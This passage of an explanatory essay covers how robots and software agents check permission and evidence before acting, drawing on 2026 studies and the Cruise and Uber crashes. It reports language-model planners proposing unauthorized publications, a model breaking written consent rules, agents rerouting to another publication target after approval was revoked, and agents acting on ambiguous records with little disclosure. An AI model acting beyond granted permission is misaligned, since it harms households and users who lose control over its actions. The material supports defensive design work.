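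The gateway also blocks all motion until the model records its current beliefs about the task. These include a few critical premises, such as "the gripper is holding the mug", each marked pending, supported, contradicted or unknown. A separate record contains the evidence. This separation is close to the one between accepted propositions and attestations, although the model itself maintains the list of beliefs.

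In 210 simulated episodes, GPT-6 Astra completed 59.2% of tasks with Auriga and 22.5% with a reference interface. Besides the gateway, Auriga had better measuring tools and a higher reasoning setting, so the test does not isolate the gateway's contribution.

The gateway's conditions for admitting a motion concern whether a path exists and whether the arm is following it, not whether the motion is authorized. Its warnings about obstacles are only advice, which the model may ignore. Nothing in the described conditions would stop the robot from pouring away the cook's stock. Because no motion can bypass the gateway, it is a good place for the software to enforce a household's permissions, and a designer could add AuthGuard-R's checks there.

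### Permission that the camera cannot see

A program at the gateway can only use the information it receives. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, state exactly when that information is enough to settle a question of permission. Let *Y*(*S*, *a*) be 1 if request *a* is permissible in state *S* and 0 if it is not, and let *O*(*S*) be what the program observes in that state. The observations are sufficient if and only if

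$$O(S) = O(S') \;\Rightarrow\; Y(S,a) = Y(S',a)$$

for all states *S* and *S'* and every request *a*. In words, whenever two states look the same to the program, the permissions in them must be the same too.

A program that decides from *O* must treat two identical observations alike. If two states produce the same observation but the action is permissible in only one of them, the program gets one of them wrong. If permission never differs between states that look the same, the program can assign the right answer to each observation.

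Suppose the robot's software receives only a transcript that reads "carry the pot to the sink". The speaker could be the cook or a guest with no authority over the pot. If each is equally likely, any rule based on the transcript alone will be right about authorization half the time on average, even if the software uses a more capable language model. A sharper image of the pot would not help, because the pot looks the same whether or not the cook has given permission. The software needs another fact, such as a confirmation from the cook's phone.

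Li and colleagues study software agents, not robots. In their example, two writers contribute to a file, each with permission to edit certain parts. Swapping their permissions leaves the finished file the same but changes whether an agent may publish it. In tests with language models, agents solved all 32 such cases when they had records of who had permission, and none when they didn't.

Planners sometimes proposed unauthorized actions even when they had the relevant permission records. In a separate test, Li and colleagues presented the same records either as raw receipts or in a structured format. DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed an unauthorized publication in all eight unauthorized cases with the raw receipts and in none with the structured format. GPT-5.4 Nano did so in one of the eight with the raw receipts and in six with the structured format. The experimenters then ran the proposals based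 on the structured format through a conventional program that checked permission. It blocked all six unauthorized proposals and carried out all twelve valid authorized ones. A format that reduces unauthorized proposals from one planner may increase them from another, so a program outside the planner should check permission.

### Why good performance is poor evidence of respect for permission

If robots have permission in every test, a robot that checks permission can get the same score as one that ignores it.

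*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) examines a common way that physical agents lose authorization rules. Developers give a language model a *skill*, a package of instructions for a task such as starting a living-room camera. Some instructions explain how to operate the camera, and others require the consent of all affected residents. When a more capable model arrives, the developers delete instructions that it no longer seems to need. If every resident consents in every test, deleting the consent rule doesn't change the score.

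The experimenters applied this procedure to twelve skills and four models. They deleted an instruction if success on permitted tasks stayed within a set margin without it. This removed between 94.5% and 97.9% of the instructions and left none in 31 of the 48 resulting versions. All 48 still passed the kind of test the developers use.

They then kept the request, the device and the settings the same but changed one fact at a time so that, for example, a resident had not consented or the evidence of permission was invalid. Each model faced 108 such requests under each of four arrangements. The table gives the number that led to a forbidden effect.

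| Model | Full instructions | After deletion | Permission rules put back in the instructions | Permission rules in a separate program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

After deletion, all twelve skills produced forbidden effects. Gemma 4 often broke the rules even when it could read them, so written rules alone were not a reliable safeguard for that model. The separate program stopped every forbidden effect in the test, but GPT-5.6 Sol then completed too few permitted tasks to meet the study's standard. Combining the program with a short statement of the model's responsibilities met the standard for all four models, with no margin.

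Almost all of this took place in a simple simulated world. Zhan and colleagues also ran the steps with one real household camera, to confirm that they could separately observe the model's proposal, the program's decision and the camera's output. That check does not show how often forbidden effects would occur in a home, but the method transfers easily to the kitchen. A tester can set up the same pot, handle and clear path twice, once with the cook's permission and once without, and count how often the robot moves the pot without permission.

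### Checking again at the moment of effect

The cook asks the robot to take the pot to the sink, and the software confirms that she may give this order. While the arm is reaching for the handle, she says, "No, leave it." The pot has not moved and the path is still clear, so a final check of only the kitchen's physical state would let the robot continue.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, addresses the equivalent problem in software agents, which may read an approval, prepare a change and apply it later. He proposes *commit-time authorization*: at the moment the change takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover it. A complete justification contains:

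- a live approval from someone entitled to give it;
- the facts that the approval depended on, still true;
- any earlier steps it requires, completed;
- a match between the approved action and the exact action about to happen;
- permission to use the chosen route, such as a branch of the plan that nobody has cancelled.

The same permission must meet every condition for authorizing an action. Suppose the cook permits the robot to carry the pot with its lid on. She then takes the lid off and permits the robot to carry the open pot, but later withdraws this second permission, leaving the first in force. A program that checks each condition separately might find that the first permission is in force and that the second matches the pot's present state, and wrongly conclude that the robot may carry the pot. Both records are authentic, but no permission in force covers carrying the open pot.

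Such failures have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories for three AI agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the agent relied on an approval after a relevant fact had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

In his tests, agents based on three models fixed bugs in code and were about to publish the result when their approval was revoked without notice. A service that checked only whether the code was unchanged published all twelve versions anyway, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of publication published none. In eleven of the twelve cases where the second service was used, the agent then published to a test area for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named this alternative, so the agents did not have to find it themselves.

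If a permission is withdrawn and later restored, a plan made under the earlier permission may no longer be suitable. For example, the cook may say "leave it", add oil to the pot, and then allow the robot to carry it again, but the robot's earlier plan may be wrong for a pot of hot oil. Li and colleagues therefore number each period of permission, so that an approval from one period does not count in the next. When they removed these numbers from their program, six of 120 test cases ended in an unauthorized effect.

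Software can often check permission and make a change in a single operation, so nothing can happen between the two. A robot cannot do this with an action that takes eight seconds. One solution is to release the movement in half-second pieces and check permission before each, for a total of 16 checks. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements on software services, a complete check added less than a millisecond on average, so computing time need not be an obstacle.

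Stopping halfway is the harder problem. If the cook withdraws permission after four seconds, the robot is holding hot water in the middle of the kitchen and has to put it somewhere, so the household should permit a fallback in advance, such as setting the pot on the nearest heatproof surface. Pouring out the stock can't be reversed, so the software should check for permission again just before the wrist tips.

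### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved forward again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to about 12 kilometres per hour.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay put after others, and the side-impact classification triggered the command to pull over.

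The designers had authorized the car to pull over in certain circumstances, and California had licensed it to drive with nobody inside. The error was in the car's accepted belief that those circumstances applied. In AuthGuard-R's terms, the state check passed because the recorded state was wrong, as when a robot in Room 103 is recorded as being in Room 101.

Checking again just before the car moved would not have helped if the check had used the same classification. "Side impact" could describe a car that had lost a mirror or, as happened here, one with a person underneath, and moving was permissible only in the first case. Li and colleagues' proposition implies that no rule using only this label could have been right in both cases.

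The car's sensors captured more information than the label contained. Exponent reported that a side camera had the woman's lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person. The images showed the difference between the two situations, but it was lost before the software chose its response.

The manoeuvre was meant as a safety measure, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It resembles the emergency actions that AuthGuard-R authorizes in advance, and it shows why their conditions need to be written as carefully as those for any other permission. A better condition would have required evidence that nobody was under or against the car, instead of letting the software infer this from the type of impact. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software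 responded after a collision. The designer still has to decide how much evidence the car needs before moving, and how much before staying put, when the evidence is unclear.

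## How much evidence an action needs

How sure the Cruise car should have been before moving depended on how much worse it is to drag someone than to block a lane unnecessarily. Comparing how bad the two mistakes are gives the minimum probability at which a robot should act on a proposition, provided that someone entitled to authorize the action has done so.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *P* be the probability of *p*, the proposition that an action relies on. Acting when *p* is false costs *L*<sub>1</sub>, and holding back when *p* is true costs *L*<sub>2</sub>. The other two outcomes cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − *P*)*L*<sub>1</sub>, and the expected cost of holding back is *PL*<sub>2</sub>. Acting is cheaper when

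$$(1-P)L_1 < PL_2, \quad \text{which means} \quad P > \frac{L_1}{L_1+L_2}$$

Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to carrying a badly held pot, because hot water may scald someone, and a loss of 10 to leaving a well-held pot on the hob, because dinner will be late. The threshold for carrying is then 1000/1010, or 0.990. The controller's success report raised the probability that the gripper is holding the pot only to 0.957, so the robot should not carry it. Carrying the pot after such a report has an expected loss of about 43, compared with 9.6 for leaving it.

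The robot could instead lift the pot one centimetre above the ring. If the grasp has failed, this wastes a few seconds, a loss of 1. With the loss from holding back still at 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, and 0.957 is well above it.

The lift also produces new evidence. If the wrist sensor registers the pot's weight and its errors are independent of the controller's, the probability rises to 0.995 and the robot may carry the pot. If the sensor registers nothing, the probability falls to 0.55 and the robot should lower its arm. Lifting the pot before deciding whether to carry it gives an average loss of about 4.8 per grasp, half that of never carrying. But if both sensors can fail together, as when the fingers close on the grate, a weight reading raises the probability only to about 0.97, so the robot needs the camera as well.

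Nobody can say that a scald is exactly 100 times as bad as a late dinner, but the household rarely needs that precision. At a probability of 0.957, acting is worthwhile if a scald is less than about 22 times as bad as a late dinner, so the household only has to agree on whether it is.

The probability can be harder to establish than the costs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the controller's success reports are false, engineers need about 300 reports with none false. For a limit of 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

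### A weak report can be enough to stop

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a needless stop and a loss of 1,000 to a collision with a child. The robot should stop when the probability that a child is in its path exceeds 1/1001, or just under 0.1%.

A very unreliable report can reach this level. Say that a child is in the path on one trip in 10,000. The camera's program reports a child on 90% of those trips, and on 5% of trips when nobody is there. After a report, the probability is

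$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.90}{0.0001 \times 0.90 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0018$$

About 555 of every 556 reports are false, so the planner should not accept "a child is in the path" as a premise. The robot should still stop at every report, because 555 needless stops add up to a total loss of 555, while the one necessary stop prevents a loss of 1,000.

To keep moving, the robot needs a probability above 0.999 that the way is clear. A system that accepts propositions at a probability of 0.95 could therefore accept "the way is clear" and still have too little evidence to keep moving.

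| Action | Proposition it relies on | Cost if the proposition is false | Cost of holding back if it is true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the pot one centimetre | The gripper is holding the pot. | 1 | 10 | 0.091 |
| Carry the pot | The gripper is holding the pot. | 1,000 | 10 | 0.990 |
| Stop an empty arm | A child is in the path. | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Keep moving | The way is clear. | 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |

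These figures assume that needless stops do little harm. After several hundred of them, someone in the household may switch the detector off. Some stops are also dangerous in themselves. Hot water spills from the pot when the arm halts abruptly, a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step can fall over, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash behind it.

Let *C* be the harm a needless stop causes and *B* the harm that stopping prevents when a child is there. The robot should stop when the probability of a child exceeds *C*/(*C* + *B*). If a needless abrupt stop with a full pot causes 100 units of harm, and the splash reduces the harm prevented to 700, the threshold is 12.5%. At a probability of 5%, an abrupt stop would be a mistake, but carrying on at full speed might be too.

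The robot needs something in between, such as slowing down or lowering the pot. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sketches software that adjusts how freely a robot may act according to its estimate of the surroundings. In the paper's example, a care robot visiting patients' rooms may use a dim corridor only below a set speed, and may not enter a room during a clinical procedure. The software can also limit which actions are available and how long the robot may continue before the next check. If conditions get worse, it restricts the plan, hands control to a person or puts the robot in a "minimal risk condition", which for the kitchen robot might mean standing still with the pot on a worktop. Slowing down does little harm, so a weak report can justify it, while an abrupt stop with hot water needs stronger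 evidence.

### Must one know something to act on it?

Some philosophers think that what matters is knowledge, not a probability threshold. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, argue that people should treat *p* as a reason for acting only if they know that *p*. One can set out their case in three premises:

1. People criticize actions by pointing to a lack of knowledge. If a driver turns down a street because she guesses that the restaurant is there, her passenger can object that she didn't know that.
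2. A high probability does not always answer such criticism. Someone with one of 10,000 tickets for a $5,000 prize should not sell it for a cent on the ground that it will lose, although it very probably will.
3. The best explanation is that a proposition must be known before it can serve as a reason.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because the threshold also explains the lottery case. Selling a winning ticket loses almost $5,000 and keeping a losing one gives up only a cent, so the owner should sell only if the probability that the ticket will lose is at least about 0.999998. That probability is only 0.9999.

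Some actions also seem to be right without knowledge. The robot was right to stop even though there was almost certainly no child. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that the reason for stopping was that there was some chance of a child, which can be known. But the threshold rule also bases the stop on that chance. If the reply requires knowledge of the exact probability, the requirement is too strict, because 0.0018 depends on error rates that engineers can only estimate.

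Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, use the connection between knowledge and action to reach a more surprising conclusion. In their example, a stranger at a station tells a traveller that the train will stop at Foxboro. Suppose that one traveller hardly cares where it stops, while another will lose her career if she doesn't get there. The argument then runs:

1. If a person knows that *p*, she may rely on *p* in any decision that it bears on.
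2. The relaxed traveller knows that the train stops at Foxboro.
3. The worried traveller has the same evidence but should check before boarding.
4. By the first premise, she therefore does not know that the train stops there.
5. So two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know because they have different amounts at stake.

In the kitchen, this would mean that a robot could know the gripper is holding the pot when it plans the test lift, but no longer know it when it plans the carry, even though it has received no new reading.

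Jessica Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, gives a counterexample to the first premise. A surgeon who saw her patient that morning checks the notes before removing a kidney. It seems natural to say that she knows which kidney is diseased but should check anyway, because removing the wrong one would be terrible. A sceptic could instead reject the second premise by saying that a stranger's word gives neither traveller knowledge. The conclusion is also strange, since the worried traveller could apparently gain knowledge about the train by cancelling her meeting.

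The main alternative is that evidence determines what people know, and the stakes change only what they may do. This view fits the surgeon example well. But it also allows remarks such as "I know the ice will hold, but I mustn't walk on it", which sound close to contradictory. Fantl and McGrath would take that as support for their first premise.

For a robot's records, the alternative works better whichever side is right about the word "know". A planner may evaluate the lift and the carry in the same second, and a single status on *p* can't be right for both. An engineer who found that *p* had lost its status would also look for a defeater and find none. The software can keep the evidence and the 0.957 with *p*, and store the threshold with each action. *p* can still be accepted in one context and not another, as Bratman described, if the plan for the lift lists *p* as a premise.

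### Allow, deny or find out more

The test lift made the choice three-way, because the robot could gather evidence before committing itself. Suppose that a test always gives the right answer and costs *c*. It is the best option when *c* is less than the expected cost of acting and also less than that of holding back:

$$\frac{c}{L_2} < P < 1-\frac{c}{L_1}$$

Given the losses for carrying the pot and a loss of 1 for testing, the robot should test whenever *P* is between 0.1 and 0.999. Even after the weight reading has raised *P* to 0.995, another glance would be worthwhile if it were conclusive.

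Three papers from 2026 give rules for such choices. All three concern software agents, and none tested its rule on a robot. Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, discuss when an agent may reuse a skill that has worked before. Their rule is:

- *deny*, if a firm prohibition applies;
- *allow*, if no prohibition applies, the evidence meets every requirement and no unacceptable uncertainty remains;
- *test or review*, in all other cases.

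A past test counts in favour of an action only if the conditions that made the test relevant are known to still hold. A failed test may still be a defeater even if they are not.

In the paper's example, an agent's tests cover refunds of up to $100 that need no approval. The agent then receives a request for $150 in a region where a supervisor must approve refunds. The test of the data format still applies, but the evidence about the amount and the approval does not. The request goes to review, and the agent refuses it only if approval cannot be obtained. Similarly, a kitchen robot that has safely carried cold water 50 times has evidence about its grip on the handle, but little about what happens when hot oil splashes.

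Working out which old evidence still applies also takes effort. Cho and Gupta imagine a software update that affects three of twelve earlier checks. If each check takes *k* units of effort and finding the affected ones takes *h*, keeping the other nine saves 9*k* − *h*, which may be negative. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that existing methods might do equally well with the same information.

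#### Look or ask

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, start from the claims that a request takes for granted. "Take the pot to the sink" assumes that there is only one pot the cook could mean. Under their standard, an agent may act only if every such claim is in one of three states:

- *Settled*: the agent's observations show that the claim is true. The camera covers the whole hob and detects one pot.
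- *Resolved*: the agent has asked, and the user has decided. The cook says that she means the red pot.
- *Disclosed*: the agent tells the user about the doubt while she can still have the action undone. The robot moves one pot to the worktop and mentions that there is another.

Disclosure would not license pouring away the cook's stock, because by the time she objected it would be down the drain.

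This standard requires the robot to look or ask however unlikely a second match is, whereas the cost threshold would let it guess when a mistake would do little harm. Looking or asking is safer when nobody can estimate how often two pots are on the hob. But the threshold works better for two identical spoons, because a robot that had to settle which one the cook meant would soon become tiresome.

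Zhao and colleagues measured how often language-model agents acted when a request was ambiguous, using 16 types of task. In one type, the user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the experimenters vary what the search returns. The table gives the share of runs across all 16 types in which the agents carried out the requested action. The older group has 36 agents (35 for the search with a note), and the newer group consists of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

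| Matching records | What the search returned | Older agents | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

Many older agents acted on the first record even when the search count included a second. The newer models always opened the second record when they received a count, and then never acted. When a second record existed but nothing indicated it, they acted almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's lookups return the same results whether there is one record or two, it must act equally often in both cases before it asks. A robot would have this problem if its camera program reported only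 the most likely pot, so the program should report every candidate.

In another set of tasks, agents were less likely to act on a user's false assumption when the user stated it, because the statement gave them something to check. For example, the user might ask the agent to delete a folder that contained one item. Among 27 older agents that usually acted when the folder really was empty, the average deletion rate was 67% when the user said nothing about the contents and 28% when the user wrongly said the folder was empty.

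Agents did not disclose doubt often enough. When the experimenters made the action reversible, 12 older agents acted despite a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

In a test based on an online shop, two customers had the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newer models in about a fifth. Requiring the street address before the lookup returned any account prevented these errors. With this requirement, the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode. This assumes an honest user who knows the address, but it shows that agents can ask a well-chosen question without completing fewer tasks.

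#### More evidence for riskier actions

*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) makes the required evidence depend on the action's risk. A policy rates six factors, including how severe the consequences are, how far they could spread, whether they are reversible and how uncertain the observations are. It then lists requirements, each with a condition to establish, the kinds of evidence that count and how old that evidence can be. For the test lift, the controller's report might be enough. Carrying cold water could also require a weight reading, and carrying hot water past people could require both of these and a camera image less than a second old.

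The software marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. Conflicting evidence of equal priority makes a requirement unknown. The software permits the action if every requirement is satisfied and denies it if any is violated. If a requirement is unknown, it defers the action and requests the missing evidence, or refers the case to a person if the missing item is an approval. It aborts if it can't finish the evaluation within its limits. An approval cannot override a violated requirement, so the software would deny an action that fails because the gripper is empty, even if the cook had given permission.

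He and Yu also prove that a single score can be unsafe if it adds up points without limit. Ten good weight readings could then compensate for never having checked the path. A correctly calculated probability avoids this, because weighing the pot again doesn't change the chance that a child is in the way. A language model's overall "confidence" might still rise with each extra weight reading.

The experiment simulated a database failure in which a backup copy had to take over. It included 13 scenarios and ran 390 trials of each method. The programs did not use language models.

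| Method | Takeovers without harm | Harmful takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 180 | 180 |
| Permission and fresh evidence | 120 | 30 |
| Full method | 120 | 0 |

The 180 harmless takeovers in the first row include some that went ahead after permission had been withdrawn. The many harmful ones are good evidence that checking permission cannot replace checking the facts. The full method's advantage over the second is less impressive, because all 30 failures came from one scenario, in which three approvals shared a single source of error, and He and Yu had built their method to detect exactly that problem.

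Unlike a database, which can usually wait while the software gathers evidence, a moving robot keeps moving, so a decision to defer must include what the robot should do in the meantime.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected her.

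| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
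| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never labelled the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. Each time her label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly predicted that she was standing still. Those positions were still good evidence, because a wrong label is a reason to doubt only the predictions based on it, not where the sensors had located her.

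The car didn't need the right label for the object crossing the road ahead before slowing down, because a collision would do about as much harm to a cyclist as to a pedestrian. At 3.9 seconds the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, half the maximum that Uber allowed the software, would have stopped it in about 57 metres, plus a few more while the brakes took effect. Gentle braking at that point would have done little harm, so even a small chance that the person would enter the car's lane justified it.

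Needless hard braking does more harm. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving autonomously. In 25 of them, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though the count doesn't distinguish how many followed needless braking. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second suppression because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over.

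This was a three-way decision with a bad default, because the car kept going while the software checked, and covered nearly 19 metres. Braking during the check would have done little harm if the hazard had turned out to be false. The software didn't alert the operator when the one-second check began, and she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and that Uber had supervised its operators poorly.

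The last rule in the sequence contradicted the expected-loss calculation. If maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision when the one-second delay ended, the software applied it. If a collision had become unavoidable, the software only slowed the car gradually. It therefore braked less when a collision was most certain, although a slower impact does less harm. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

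Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations because the slower car gave her time to get past. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h.

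According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software after the crash so that it no longer suppressed braking, braked even when this could only reduce the force of a crash, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber ran the crash data through the new version and reported that it would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

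Uber also reported that removing the suppression, along with its other changes, had not increased hard braking for false alarms. That is some evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, but by then the cars were driving no faster than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At the Tempe car's speed, the software would have to judge hazards from further away, where false alarms could be more common.

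## Robots whose learned policies hold no explicit propositions

Uber's software stored a label and a predicted path for the woman its car hit, so investigators could trace its errors second by second. A robot controlled by a *vision-language-action model* may leave no such entries. This kind of model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, and no part of it has to contain the statement "the gripper is holding the pot". In the kitchen it would work like this:

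1. The software cuts each camera image into patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words "carry the pot to the sink" and the current angles of the arm's joints.
2. The network's layers combine these lists repeatedly, using weights set in training.
3. The last layers produce a short run of motor commands, perhaps for the next second. Some models, such as π<sub>0</sub>, start from random commands and refine them in several passes into a smooth movement.
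4. The robot carries out the first part of the run, takes new images and starts again.

Training adjusts the network's weights until the network outputs commands that resemble those in human demonstrations. The numbers inside the network may well reflect whether the robot's hand is holding a pot, because the right movement depends on that. But this information has no label, source or time attached.

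A technician who finds the finger gauge faulty therefore has no accepted proposition to withdraw. The cook has a similar problem with permissions, because the network outputs joint movements, none of which is labeled "pour out the pot".

### The case for leaving propositions out

Robots can perform well without explicit records. On two simulated kitchen tasks, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* reports an average reward of up to 0.99 out of 1 for networks that generated only movements. It also states that predicting outcomes explicitly is not strictly necessary for high reward on a fixed set of tasks.

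A network that works from the latest image also stores no entry that can go stale, as Mars Polar Lander's touchdown entry did. And propositions leave out detail that a camera image keeps, such as how a badly gripped pot is hanging.

Someone also has to choose the propositions. *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kwok, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) argues for explicit records but acknowledges that most symbolic approaches rely heavily on handcrafting and cannot scale to the complexity of the real world.

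Training a network to attach words to its internal states can damage those states. Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, gave a small model 64 internal symbols and trained them with object names. In the standard setup, the model used only about two of the symbols. With adjustments that kept more symbols in use, it named objects correctly less than 10% of the time. Freezing the symbols and using a separate table to count how often each name occurred with each symbol worked much better. The experiments used toy environments and a scripted teacher, so they don't show that larger robot models have the same problem.

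Finally, if the network does not use the list of propositions, an engineer who reads the list may wrongly conclude that it explains the arm's movements.

These arguments are weaker when the robot needs to know something the current image doesn't show, such as whether a patient has already taken her tablet or whether the cook has withdrawn her permission. Kwok and colleagues also argue that people and robots need a shared, explicit account of the situation to resolve ambiguous requests, though their short position paper contains no experiments.

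### PACTS: predicting conditions along with the movement

One way to add propositions is to have the network generate them. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACTS, whose networks produce a movement **x** together with a table **z** of predicted conditions. For each coming time step, **z** gives every condition a value between 0 and 1. The network learns the joint distribution

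$$p_\theta(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{o}_t)$$

where **o**<sub>t</sub> is the current observation. Suppose the robot can move a pot to the back ring by lifting it or by sliding it, and does each half the time. If the software sampled the movement and the outcome separately, half of the pairs would not match, such as a slide with the prediction "the pot is off the hob". PACTS refines both from random noise in the same passes, so it can learn which outcome belongs to which movement.

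People supply the list of conditions and mark when each one changes in the demonstrations. The developers tested PACTS on PushBarrier, a two-dimensional game of opening a barrier and pushing blocks, and on two RoboMimic kitchen tasks in a three-dimensional simulator. They compared it with two separate networks, one for movements and one for conditions. The table shows five of the eight combinations of task set, network type and training method.

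| Test | Reward, movements only | Reward, PACTS | Accuracy of conditions, separate network | Accuracy of conditions, PACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushBarrier, UNet, denoising | 0.83 | 1.00 | 79.4% | 93.8% |
| PushBarrier, Transformer, flow matching | 0.62 | 0.72 | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| RoboMimic, UNet, denoising | 0.93 | 0.96 | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| RoboMimic, Transformer, denoising | 0.97 | 0.93 | 88.4% | 88.0% |
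| RoboMimic, UNet, flow matching | 0.99 | 0.91 | 88.3% | 82.5% |

PACTS predicted conditions more accurately in all four PushBarrier combinations, but in only two of the four RoboMimic combinations. Each reward comes from only seven runs per task, so most of the differences in reward are uncertain. The results give little reason to add predicted conditions just to improve movements.

This lets a planner combine skills. In one PushBarrier run, the experimenters shut a door that the robot had opened. The predicted conditions changed, and the planner had the robot reopen the door before continuing with the block. The developers also had a real arm pack chosen subsets of coloured cubes, but they report no success rate for it.

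The control loop can turn a prediction into an accepted proposition without an observation to confirm it, which would matter with hot water. At each step the robot carries out one command and takes a new image. The program then decides whether the skill has achieved its effect by using a value that the network predicted for that moment before the image was taken. If the value exceeds 0.5, the planner treats the condition as true. The next skill starts from the new image and may correct a mistake, but if the condition was the final goal, the program stops. A verifier that judged the new image would fix this weakness.

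The 0.5 threshold is also far too low for carrying a hot pot, which needed a probability of 0.990. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* warns that the values may not be calibrated, so raising the threshold would not be enough. Engineers would first have to check how often conditions with a value of 0.99 turn out to be true.

### REALM: when a prediction becomes the current state

REALM keeps its records in a spatial model outside the program that moves the robot. The model consists of millions of small coloured blobs that together reproduce a scene from any angle. In the developers' study, a robot had to fetch a blue ball from under a garden table and leave it beside a conifer, then later put it on the table. REALM updates the model in three stages:

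1. *Predict*: it moves the ball's blobs to the place where the plan would release the ball.
2. *Reconcile*: it collects images of the changed scene and compares them with the prediction.
3. *Commit*: it refits the affected part of the model, runs its checks and makes the result the current state.

The initial garden had 6,125,086 blobs. An early rule assigned 724 of them to the ball, including bits of the table and the ground, which would have moved with the ball. A stricter rule reduced this to 254, and the first prediction then left every other blob unchanged.

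For the second instruction, the software located the ball 1.9 centimetres from its predicted position and 3.7 metres from its old one. This does not confirm the prediction, because the software searched pictures that it had rendered from its own model, in which it had already moved the ball. An image-generation model supplied the "new" views, and the distances in them came from the prediction. No robot touched a ball in this study, and the dissertation states that the results do not establish physical success.

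The difficult case arises between the first two stages. Once a prediction has passed checks on the plan and the geometry, REALM can make it the current state before any image from after the action arrives. The dissertation calls this "provisional authority". If the reconciled version later fails its checks, REALM keeps the previous current state, which may be the unobserved prediction. Even when reconciliation succeeds, REALM restores the ball to its predicted position after fitting the images. As described, a real photograph of the ball lying on the path could lead REALM to reject the update, but it would not move the ball in the model.

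Such an entry is not attested, because no source has reported the ball beside the conifer. If the planner uses the entry as a premise anyway, it has accepted it based on the plan alone. It would be better to mark the entry "predicted, not yet observed" and accept it only for drawing up the next plan and deciding where to point the camera. The system should not accept it for actions that would do harm if the prediction were wrong.

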